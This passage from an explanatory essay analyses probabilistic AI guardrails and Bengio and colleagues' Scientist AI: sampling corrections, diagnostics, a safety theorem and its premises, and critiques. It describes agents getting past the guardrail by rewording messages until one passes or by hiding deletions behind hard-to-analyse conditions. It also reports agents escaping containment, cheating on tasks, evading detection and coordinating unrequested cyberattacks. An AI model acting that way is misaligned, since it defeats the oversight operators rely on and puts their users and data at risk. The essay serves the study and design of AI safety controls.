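Unequal weights suggest that q is inaccurate. The usual measure of this inequality is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same, and approaches one if one draw has nearly all the weight. In the run above it is 957 out of 1,000 draws, which looks excellent even though q's own estimate of the risk was only a third of the correct value.

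The next table includes a worse sampler, which gives the live-data theory a probability of one in 50,000.

| q for the live-data theory | Times drawn in 1,000 | Weighted estimate of harm | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.0133 | 957 |
| 0.00002 | 0 (98% of runs) | 0.0013 | 1,000 |
| 0.00002 | 1 (2% of runs) | 0.30 | 4 |

The effective sample size is perfect in runs that miss the danger entirely and very low in the rare runs that find it. With enough draws, it would settle at about 5% of the number of draws, but a guardrail with 1,000 draws almost never gets a low value as a warning.

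The Pareto diagnostic fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails, to the largest weights and reports the curve's shape as a number, k. If k is above 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, and statisticians commonly distrust the estimate once k exceeds about 0.7. If q and the exact posterior are bell curves with the same center, and q has a fraction r of the correct width, k is 1 − r². So k is 0.36 if q has 80% of the correct width, and 0.75 if it has half.

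Checking the importance weights for a heavy tail can reveal that the amortized posterior q is too narrow before the effective sample size collapses. But if q never proposes the live-data theory, the weights on the theories it does propose are equal, so there is no heavy tail to detect.

Pareto smoothing also replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, so that a single draw doesn't dominate the estimate. But a draw with a very large weight may be a dangerous theory to which q gave too little probability, so the guardrail should check how much harm the theory predicts before shrinking its weight.

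For GFlowNets, the weights also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Choi and colleagues point out that the trajectory-balance loss on a path is the squared difference between the log of the path's weight and the network's estimate of log Z. If training has brought this loss close to zero on the paths the network generates, new draws will have nearly equal weights. Equal weights are then mostly evidence that training worked on those paths, and they provide no information about the paths the network avoids.

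Even a small error in q can ruin the weights when theories have many parameters. If q is 10% too narrow in each of 16 independent parameters, the effective sample size is about 64% of the draws. It falls to 6% with 100 parameters and practically zero with 1,000, where the guardrail would need about two trillion draws to get the equivalent of one draw from the true posterior.

### Populations and chains

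Sequential Monte Carlo divides the correction into smaller steps. With a GFlowNet, it works like this:

1. Start with a population of empty theories, all with equal weights.
2. Let the network extend each one by a step, such as adding a statement.
3. Adjust each weight by comparing the change in the partial theory's estimated score with the probability that the network gave to the step.
4. Copy partial theories with large weights and drop those with small ones.
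5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the theories are complete.

The population of samples in sequential Monte Carlo approaches the exact posterior as it grows, provided that the network assigns every theory a nonzero probability. Choi and colleagues see this as an advantage over a purely amortized sampler, which may never reach the target, however many samples it produces. On artificial problems and on the shapes of a small molecule, they report better results from combining the two approaches than from either alone. However, those experiments used sequential Monte Carlo to help train the network, not to correct a trained network's estimate before a decision.

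The network also scores the partial theories, and only the last step uses the real prior and likelihood. If the network underrates the statement "the script follows links", the algorithm can drop every theory that begins with it before computing any of their real scores. With a population of 100 and survivors drawn independently, a partial theory with 1% of the weight has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single round of copying.

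MCMC can instead improve theories that are already complete. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes a procedure that moves from fast to slow inference as needed. It starts with draws from the network and computes Pareto-smoothed weights for them. If that isn't enough, it uses the weights to choose starting points for many short Markov chains, which run in parallel on graphics processors. Each chain needs fewer steps because it starts from a good point.

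Choosing the starting points by weight is important when the posterior has separate clusters. Suppose a dangerous cluster has 2% of the probability under the exact posterior but only 0.5% under q. Short chains seldom cross between clusters, so if they start from unweighted draws, about 0.5% of them will end in the dangerous cluster. Starting from weighted draws raises this to about 2%. But if q never proposes the dangerous cluster, all the chains will explore the harmless one and agree with each other, so the usual convergence check, which compares chains, will not detect the problem.

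The chains in this workflow use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior and so requires continuous parameters. Theories made of sentences or program code have no such slope. A chain over such theories would have to add, remove or replace statements, and it might pass through many implausible theories on the way from a harmless explanation to a dangerous one.

### Theories without a likelihood

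All of these methods need a score for each theory. That is a problem even in science, because researchers often choose amortized inference when nobody can calculate the likelihood. Jedhoff and colleagues list fast inference with an intractable likelihood among the main benefits of amortized inference. Without a likelihood or an approximation to one, researchers can't compute the weights needed to correct the result.

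Theories in natural language are harder still. It isn't clear what probability the theory "the script follows links into the live database" assigns to the exact contents of a server log, because it leaves out almost everything that determines those contents, including who was using the server and what other programs were running. A complete theory would supply the probability, but Bengio and colleagues expect complete theories to be too large for efficient calculation.

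A language model could estimate the probability of each log entry given the theory, and the guardrail could multiply the estimates, but small errors would compound. If the language model overestimates the probability of each entry by 1% under one theory and is exact under its rival, the ratio of their likelihoods is wrong by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 entries. The guardrail would then correct q towards the wrong posterior, and the diagnostics could all show no problem.

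So the evidence from gravitational waves doesn't carry over to a guardrail for open-ended requests. It would apply much better to a narrow guardrail with an explicit model, such as one that controls the pressure in a chemical reactor.

### Hard cases

No refinement method can be both fast and accurate on every problem if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating posterior probabilities in Bayesian networks (models that break a joint probability down into causes and effects) is NP-hard, even if errors of almost one half are acceptable.

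For example, a server program might have 100 on–off settings, each equally likely to be on or off. A faulty version deletes data whenever the settings satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and a correct version never does. The two versions are equally likely beforehand. An alarm goes off if the program deletes data. If the version is correct, the alarm goes off by mistake with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰.

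Suppose the alarm goes off. If at least one combination of settings satisfies the conditions, the faulty version triggers the alarm with a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, far above the rate of false alarms, so its posterior probability is almost one. If no combination does, the faulty version can't have triggered the alarm, and its posterior probability is zero. Anyone who can estimate this probability with an error below one half can therefore tell whether a dangerous combination exists. Finding out whether any of the about 10³⁰ combinations satisfies the conditions is the satisfiability problem, and no known method always solves it without taking exponentially longer as the number of settings grows.

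Training a network in advance probably doesn't avoid this. Complexity theorists think it very unlikely that any network of moderate size could answer all such questions correctly, no matter how long it was trained.

This result is about the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. Programs routinely solve satisfiability problems with thousands of variables when the conditions have a helpful structure. But an agent that chooses its own script could hide a deletion behind conditions that are deliberately hard to analyze. A guardrail can respond by rejecting any script it can't analyze in the time available. If it instead approves scripts when its search times out, the agent can get a deletion approved by making the search take too long.

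### Why rejecting is easier than accepting

In the satisfiability example, one combination of settings is enough to prove that the faulty version can delete data, and anyone can check it quickly. Proving that no such combination exists may require ruling out every combination, and no known form of proof is always short.

The plausible-set rule has a similar asymmetry, because a single plausible theory with a harm probability above C is enough for a rejection. The guardrail can test plausibility without computing the exact posterior, by checking whether

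score(τ) ≥ α × (score(τ) + the scores of all more probable theories).

Here the score is the prior times the likelihood. The intractable sum in Bayes' rule divides both sides, so it cancels.

If a search finds a dangerous theory but misses some of the more probable ones, the right-hand side is too small and the test is easier to pass. The dangerous theory may then count as plausible when it shouldn't, but the missed theories can't cause it to drop out of the set. For example, if the search finds the logs and live-data theories but not the temporary-files theory, the live-data theory's share of the total is 20% instead of 2%. With α at 0.05, the guardrail rejects a script that the complete calculation would allow.

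If the search instead misses the live-data theory, the guardrail finds no sign of danger and accepts the script. Acceptance is harder to check than rejection, because it assumes that the search missed no theory that would justify rejecting the script, while a rejection is based on a theory that someone can inspect. More samples can make an oversight less likely, but how much they help depends on the probability that q gives the missing theory, which is unknown.

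This makes amortized samplers better suited to raising alarms than to clearing actions. A poorly calibrated sampler could still be useful if it is good at generating dangerous theories that turn out to score well. Rejections can still be wrong, because a tiny α makes the rule overcautious.

A guardrail that averages over theories has less of this asymmetry, because it overestimates the risk if it misses harmless theories and underestimates it if it misses dangerous ones. A single theory justifies rejection only if its posterior probability times its harm probability exceeds the threshold C, and that posterior depends on the sum over all theories.

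### What could certify an acceptance

If the set of theories is small, the guardrail can check them all, as in the exploding bandit, which has 1,024 theories. At a million theories per second, checking every string of 40 binary digits would take about 13 days, but checking every string of 60 digits would take about 37,000 years.

The guardrail can sometimes rule out theories without scoring them one by one. A theory can be plausible only if its score is at least α times the highest score of any theory. So the guardrail can safely accept an action once it has shown that every theory with a harm probability above C scores less than α times the best score found so far. If it had an upper limit on the scores of all theories that start in a certain way, and that limit was below this threshold, it could discard them all at once.

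Under the description-length prior, this makes the search finite. The likelihood of discrete data is at most one, so a theory's score can't exceed its prior, which halves with each bit of length. Suppose the best theory found is 100 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and α is about 2⁻¹⁰⁴, the value required earlier for a 95% guarantee when the true theory has 100 bits. Then no theory longer than 1,204 bits can be plausible, but more than 10³⁶² theories are within that limit. Some of them store the entire record in compressed form and still have about 100 bits left to describe a disaster.

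A tighter upper limit on the likelihood would shorten the search, but finding one requires proving that no short program explains the data much better than the best theory found so far. This usually can't be done for general programs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, takes another route, formal verification. It combines a model of the world, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The model can be a probability distribution over many hypotheses, and the guarantee can be probabilistic. Bengio and colleagues use the same structure, with their harm bound as the verifier's test. They consider it an open question whether the wider program is feasible.

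A verifier is most useful when a proof holds under many theories. Suppose every theory under consideration implies that a process without write permission can't change the live database. A proof that the cleanup script never gets that permission then rules out this kind of data loss under all of them, including those no sampler has proposed. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one, so the guardrail could require the agent to supply the proof with the script.

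The proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premise is true. If the permission system has a bug, the guardrail needs a theory that includes the bug, and must again estimate how plausible that theory is. But the proof still narrows the question considerably. Designers can also make the question easier to answer by limiting the action itself, for example by running the script on a copy of the server with no connection to the original. There is no comparable way to isolate the effects of requests whose success people can recognize but not specify in advance, such as advice to a patient or a business plan.

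### The Explainer

The Scientist AI refines its estimate by averaging over the Explainer's statements instead of using the Predictor's direct answer. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, the system samples which ones are true, and the Predictor estimates the harm for each sample. The final answer is the average of these estimates.

Suppose the Predictor's direct answer for the cleanup script is 0.004. The Explainer proposes the statement "the script follows links into the live database". If the Predictor gives the statement a probability of 2% and puts the risk at 0.6 if it is true and 0.0013 if it is false, the average is

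0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.0013 = 0.0133.

The guardrail now rejects the script. The Explainer combined estimates that the Predictor could make separately but had not combined in the direct answer.

Bengio and colleagues compare such statements to a sketch of a proof, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than an immediate guess can. The statements also leave a record that people can inspect. When a query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include among its statements the possibility that the claim is true. For example, if an engineer has written that the script follows links, the Explainer must include the possibility that it does. This requirement helps cover dangers that someone has written about, but not those that nobody has.

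A small sample may never include a case in which an improbable statement is true, so sampling can lose some of the benefit. When there are only a few statements, the system should calculate the harm for every combination of truth values and weight each result by that combination's probability, as in the sum above.

The larger weakness is that the Predictor scores its own statements. If it gives the link statement a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%, the average is about 0.0019 and the guardrail approves the script. Importance weighting would compare the network's probability with a separately computed prior and likelihood. The Explainer has no such outside score, and the 2026 paper describes it as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth".

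Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so a misleading argument should conflict with the Predictor's other answers at some point. This should catch many careless errors, but like the consistency checks on language models, it can miss a consistent underestimate of how often scripts follow links. Correcting such an underestimate would require outside evidence.

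The design allows for such evidence, since the system may use tools to reduce the error on a particular query as long as the results serve only as information for the Predictor and don't train it to influence the world. A guardrail could run the script on an isolated copy of the server and give the Predictor the resulting log. This would test the link statement, unless the script behaves differently on the copy.

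The guardrail could also compare the direct answer with the average over statements. A large difference would be a good reason to investigate, but agreement would be weak evidence of safety because both answers come from the same network. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, a separate estimator of the Predictor's error, so that the guardrail could use a stricter threshold when the error seems large. Anyone who built it would face the same shortage of known correct answers that makes the safety margin hard to measure.

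### Abstaining

When refinement leaves the risk unclear, the guardrail can withhold the answer or block the action without having to prove that the action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recommend doing so in safety-critical uses whenever the approximation error may be large.

The cost of human review depends on how often the guardrail fails to settle a case. Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions a day and the guardrail settles 99% of them quickly. If people review the remaining 10,000 and take five minutes over each, the company needs about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. The guardrail could use more computation on these cases first, but the hardest ones may still be unresolved. The company would also face constant pressure to loosen the threshold, particularly if most of the blocked actions turn out to be harmless.

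Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Suppose the server's disk is nearly full, and without the cleanup script there is a 2% chance that the server will crash and lose customer data. Running the script carries a risk of 1.33%. A guardrail with a fixed threshold of 1% blocks the script and so increases the risk. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the two options and allows the script, because running it lowers the log-odds of harm by about 0.4. The estimate for doing nothing matters as much as the estimate for acting, so the guardrail has to refine both.

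Bengio and colleagues analyze only settings in which withholding an answer is the conservative choice. They say that for an agent that acts in the world, designers need a cautious default action or policy to fall back on. For example, if the guardrail stops an agent halfway through moving a database, leaving the data split between two servers could be worse than finishing or reversing the move. The designers would have to prepare a safe way to reverse the move before the agent starts, and the guardrail should take that into account when it approves the first step.

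## The argument that dangerous errors would have to be coordinated

Refinement can't correct every error, so a deployed Predictor will still be wrong about some actions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply. They argue that the gravest harms require many wrong judgments that fit together, and that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors are coordinated in this way.

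The argument starts by identifying intention from observable behavior. A system reliably reaches a difficult outcome if it aims at it, and almost never does otherwise. To reach such an outcome reliably, a search needs some signal of how close it is. The Scientist AI design tries to keep every such signal out of the Predictor's training.

### A guardrail based on log-odds

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event, H, in two cases: if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)]. The guardrail withholds the answer if

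log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α.

A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with α = 2 would withhold that answer. This α is a threshold on the rise in risk and is unrelated to the fraction α that defines the plausible set.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm, so the system outputs "noprediction" instead.

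Both estimates are averages over the posterior, not the highest harm probability in a plausible set. Suppose the risk of losing customer data is 0.001 if the cleanup script doesn't run and averages 0.0133 if it does, a rise of 2.6 in log-odds. Under the live-data theory alone, the risk of running it is 0.6, a rise of 7.3. With the threshold α at 3, the averaging guardrail allows the script, while one that used the worst plausible theory would block it. The plausible-set guarantee doesn't apply to averages, so only their much looser bound remains, which is 0.80 for this script.

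Using log-odds restores some caution when the baseline risk is very low. If withholding an answer carries a risk of one in a million, a theory with a posterior probability of 0.0001 and a harm probability of 0.6 raises the log-odds by about 4.1. If the baseline risk is 5%, even a theory with a posterior probability of 2% and the same harm probability raises them by only 0.2. The rule therefore works best against harms that would almost never happen if the answer were withheld.

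The argument also depends on predicting what would happen if the Predictor gave a particular answer. In each case the system either releases the answer or withholds it, so nobody observes both outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training the Predictor on these hypothetical questions, and they describe evaluating them accurately as an open problem.

### A limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

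Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that always abstains. This limit applies to the whole deployment, whereas α applies to a single answer. The definition uses the exact posterior's probabilities, so it excludes dangers that are not apparent from the evidence.

Training involves chance, for example in the network's starting weights and the order of the data, so it could produce many different Predictors. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one. The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands by training loss and uses two constants:

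- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the distribution of random starting networks.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

At every training step,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof writes the probability as a sum over the bands. Each term is the probability that the Predictor is in the band, times the probability that a Predictor in that band is dangerous. Before training, the second factor is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. So each term is at most the probability of the band times C_bad × R_shell. The band probabilities add up to one, so the total is at most C_bad × R_shell.

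For example, suppose training ends in one band 70% of the time and in a second band 30% of the time. Before training, one in a billion Predictors in the first band and four in a billion in the second are dangerous, and training multiplies these shares by at most 100. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.3 × 4 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem's simpler limit is 4 × 10⁻⁷.

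The algebra requires only that C_bad be finite, but the argument depends on both constants being small. If C_bad were a billion, the limit in this example would be 4, which rules out nothing. The limit also doesn't shrink as the loss falls, because it uses the worst band. The theorem alone doesn't show that a more accurate Predictor is less likely to be dangerous, although LawZero says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other.

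### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the case for a small R_shell with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe psychological harm to many initially healthy users. They suppose that causing it takes gradual influence over 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users, and that the guardrail must wrongly allow all of those turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

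They warn that the 1% is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume the mistakes are independent. R_shell is the actual share of Predictors that make the whole pattern of mistakes, however those mistakes are related.

An appendix to the paper makes the argument geometrically, treating a Predictor's deviations from the exact posterior as a direction in a space with one dimension for each query. Suppose 10,000 of a million queries matter for the harm. In a random direction, about 1% of the total squared deviation falls on those 10,000 queries. If a Predictor is dangerous only when at least 2% falls on them, then by the appendix's formula the share of dangerous directions is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

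The comparison has to be among Predictors with similar loss. Most random networks are harmless because they can't predict anything, so their harmlessness is little evidence about networks that can. The argument by Bengio and colleagues therefore requires dangerous Predictors to be rare even among the very few random networks that would happen to predict well.

### Training without reward for consequences

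The rarity of dangerous Predictors among random networks isn't enough to make C_bad small. Networks that predict well are also extremely rare, yet training finds them reliably because the loss guides it towards them. C_bad can be small only if nothing similarly guides training towards dangerous Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training. Neither the training objective nor the update rule may reward or penalize a Predictor for the effects its answers would have once it is deployed, and designers may not use those effects to choose which saved version to keep. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. The podcast host Robert Wiblin compares the intended result to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

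Forecasts about people are harder to keep neutral, because people react to them. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup player who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the game. A forecaster who isn't playing can have the same incentive if the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose a forecaster says a bank has a 30% chance of collapse, most depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 30%. If the forecaster had said 99%, depositors would have rushed to withdraw their money, and the chance really would have been 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected log loss is 0.61 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second. Designers who kept whichever Predictor scored best after deployment would therefore favor one that causes bank runs.

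Consequence-invariant training avoids this by scoring the Predictor only against a fixed dataset. If several forecasts would each come true once released, the scaffold (the ordinary code around the Predictor) chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the safest one.

The rule may be hard to follow over several generations of a product. If a company discards each Predictor that causes a known accident and keeps the rest, it is selecting Predictors by their consequences, and it may end up with one whose harms go unnoticed. The design allows the company to add a record of the accident to the dataset and train a new Predictor on it.

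The paper also defines consequence-invariance formally, using relabelings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One example is swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. For every such relabeling, the objective must give a Predictor and its relabeled version the same loss, and training must be as likely to make a given change to the Predictor as the matching change to the relabeled version. The exact posterior stays the same under relabeling, because neither the prior nor the data changes.

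In one example, a number moves up or down at random, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the moves. A Predictor with this symmetry can steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, but it can't steer it to +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. The protection this symmetry gives depends on how many equally probable alternatives a harmful outcome has, and on whether the query language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it. They also concede that formal consequence-invariance is hard to test or certify from a Predictor's behavior. Ordinary neural-network training probably doesn't satisfy it exactly, since a network may learn one labeling more easily than another.

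### The premises

The theorem's algebra uses only the first premise in the table, but the full safety argument needs all of them.

| Premise | Role in the argument | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors in any band by at most C_bad | Makes the theorem true | Informal argument from consequence-invariance |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band | Makes the limit small | Geometric argument, not established for any specific danger |
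| Training doesn't reward consequences | Gives a reason to expect a small C_bad | A rule the designers have to follow |
| Nobody has built the prior or dataset to steer the posterior towards harm | Keeps the training target neutral | Assumption |
| The exact posterior would keep the whole deployment within A_safe | Connects the check on each answer to the total risk | Designers must check or assume it for each deployment |

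The last premise, guardrail adequacy, doesn't follow from checking each answer. Suppose α is 0.1, and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. The guardrail correctly allows every one. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 9, which raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about 45%, even though no estimate was wrong.

If guardrail adequacy fails, the exact posterior counts as a dangerous Predictor. Most Predictors very close to it would then be dangerous too, so R_shell could be near one and the theorem would offer no reassurance. A risk budget could restore adequacy, but with A_safe at 1 and 1,000 answers, it would allow each answer to raise the odds of harm by only about 0.1%. For a deployment with no fixed end, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of method to future work.

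They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If guardrail adequacy holds and the Predictor converges to the exact posterior, the deployment becomes safe in the limit. The theorem adds a claim about the imperfect Predictors that training produces before it converges, which include any Predictor that people will actually deploy.

### Harms that take only one mistake

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but their definition of a dangerous Predictor counts harm regardless of its cause. They exclude these mistakes through their choice of H, which limits the argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

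In the cleanup script example, by contrast, one wrong approval is enough to delete the customer data. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make that mistake, R_shell is at least 1%, and the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ from the chatbot example does not apply. Many of the actions people most want a guardrail to stop, such as releasing a pathogen or shutting off a power grid, may also need only one or a few approvals.

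Designers could make the argument apply to more harms by requiring more approvals. For example, a server could let a script delete only a small batch of records at a time, with a separate check for each batch. This helps only if the Predictor doesn't make the same mistake every time.

### Errors with a common cause

The tiny numbers in the chatbot example come from treating the errors as independent. Suppose instead that one Predictor in 1,000 doesn't recognize gradual influence as harmful. If such a Predictor has a 99.99% chance of wrongly passing each critical turn, it has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000. The share of dangerous Predictors is then at least one in about 2,700, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, even though the Predictors with this flaw aren't pursuing any goal.

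The geometric argument has the same weakness. If errors on different queries tend to move together, the space has far fewer effective dimensions. Reducing the dimensions from a million to 1,000, and those that matter for the harm from 10,000 to 10, raises the upper limit on the dangerous share from 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ to 14%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can stop being rare if they line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

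Errors are likely to share causes, because a network answers every query with the same weights and generalizes by applying what it learned from one case to others. The design encourages this, because it is meant to explain many records with one belief about the world. If that belief is wrong, it produces many wrong answers that agree with one another. Existing guard models are poorly calibrated on jailbreaks, which also suggests that errors cluster, although those models were trained differently from the proposed Predictor.

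Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries. This rules out strategies that need memory, but it doesn't rule out blind spots. They also require training to give safety-relevant queries a minimum share of the weight, so that errors on them add to the loss. That minimum applies to all such queries together, so a rare kind of danger could still get almost no weight.

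Proponents' best reply is that a systematic misunderstanding should conflict with related statements elsewhere in the data, such as paraphrases, implications and contradictions. Checking for such conflicts would probably expose a Predictor that misreads the word "harm". Like other consistency checks, though, it could miss a Predictor that consistently underestimates how often gradual influence leads to harm.

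### An agent that supplies the coordination

A guardrail for AI agents faces another problem, because the agents themselves could look for a Predictor's scattered mistakes and combine them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together on cyberattacks that nobody had requested.

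In the chatbot example, if errors are independent, a typical Predictor wrongly passes about 1% of harmful messages. A chatbot that could reword each message until one passed would need about 100 attempts per turn, or a million attempts for all 10,000 turns. The harm has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if the chatbot gets one attempt per turn, but it is practically certain if the chatbot can keep trying. The operator would probably notice the roughly 990,000 rejections, but a chatbot that could predict which messages would pass could avoid most of them.

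This is consistent with the theorem, because the definition of a dangerous Predictor covers everything that follows from deploying it, including what agents do with its mistakes. But if an agent can turn scattered errors into a harmful plan, most imperfect Predictors are dangerous, so R_shell is large and the theorem gives no useful limit. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries, agents built around the Predictor and interactions between several Predictors from their guarantee. They also note that a system combining an untrusted agent with a guardrail may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't.

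The argument is still valuable in this setting. A guardrail with its own goals might deliberately help the agent it is supposed to check. If the argument is right, such help is very unlikely, and the agent has to find the guardrail's mistakes for itself.

### Critics and tests

A limited search in October 2026, which didn't cover preprint archives, found no direct reply to the theorem, but an objection to predictors in general bears on C_bad. The discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* includes the claim that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objects that designers normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, not by asking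 an advanced agent to predict.

If the claim is right, better generalization could come with goal-directedness, and C_bad could be large even though training never rewards consequences. Bengio and colleagues reply that the exact posterior, which has the lowest possible loss, has no goals. They argue that a hidden optimizer inside an imperfect Predictor would have to either appear in the Explainer's statements or cause a persistent pattern of errors that adds to the loss. They concede that beliefs the network can't express in words might never appear in those statements. The loss is also a weak check on harms that depend on few queries, because errors on those queries would add very little to it.

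*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, criticizes the wider proposal without discussing the theorem. It argues that an honest answer about how to cure cancer could include building an AI agent to do it, and that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. The guardrail should catch the dangerous answer, but only if it correctly estimates the effects of releasing that answer.

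Bengio and colleagues propose a way to refute their own claim:

1. Start many networks from random weights, train many independently, and record their losses.
2. Select narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end.
3. Search those bands for dangerous Predictors, for example by having testers attack them.
4. If a band contains many, reject the claim that R_shell is small.

They also suggest a test of C_bad. Researchers could check whether anything the optimizer responds to, such as the gradients, predicts which Predictors are dangerous among those with similar loss. If so, training might concentrate on the dangerous ones by accident.

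These tests could refute the argument but couldn't confirm it. Even if none of 1,000 independently trained Predictors were dangerous, the true share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Random starting networks almost never have a low loss, so estimating R_shell in the bands that matter would require special sampling methods. Testers would also have to use a substitute for the exact posterior, which they would need to know which Predictors were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither constant can be computed directly in practice.

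LawZero has not announced results from any of these tests. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), part of LawZero's new funding will pay for computing infrastructure, which large training experiments would need. A small version of the tests would need little computing power. The exploding bandit has only 1,024 theories, so researchers could train thousands of small Predictors on it and compare each with the exact posterior. They would have to change the bandit so that an explosion takes several wrong approvals instead of one. They could then measure how often the errors share a cause.
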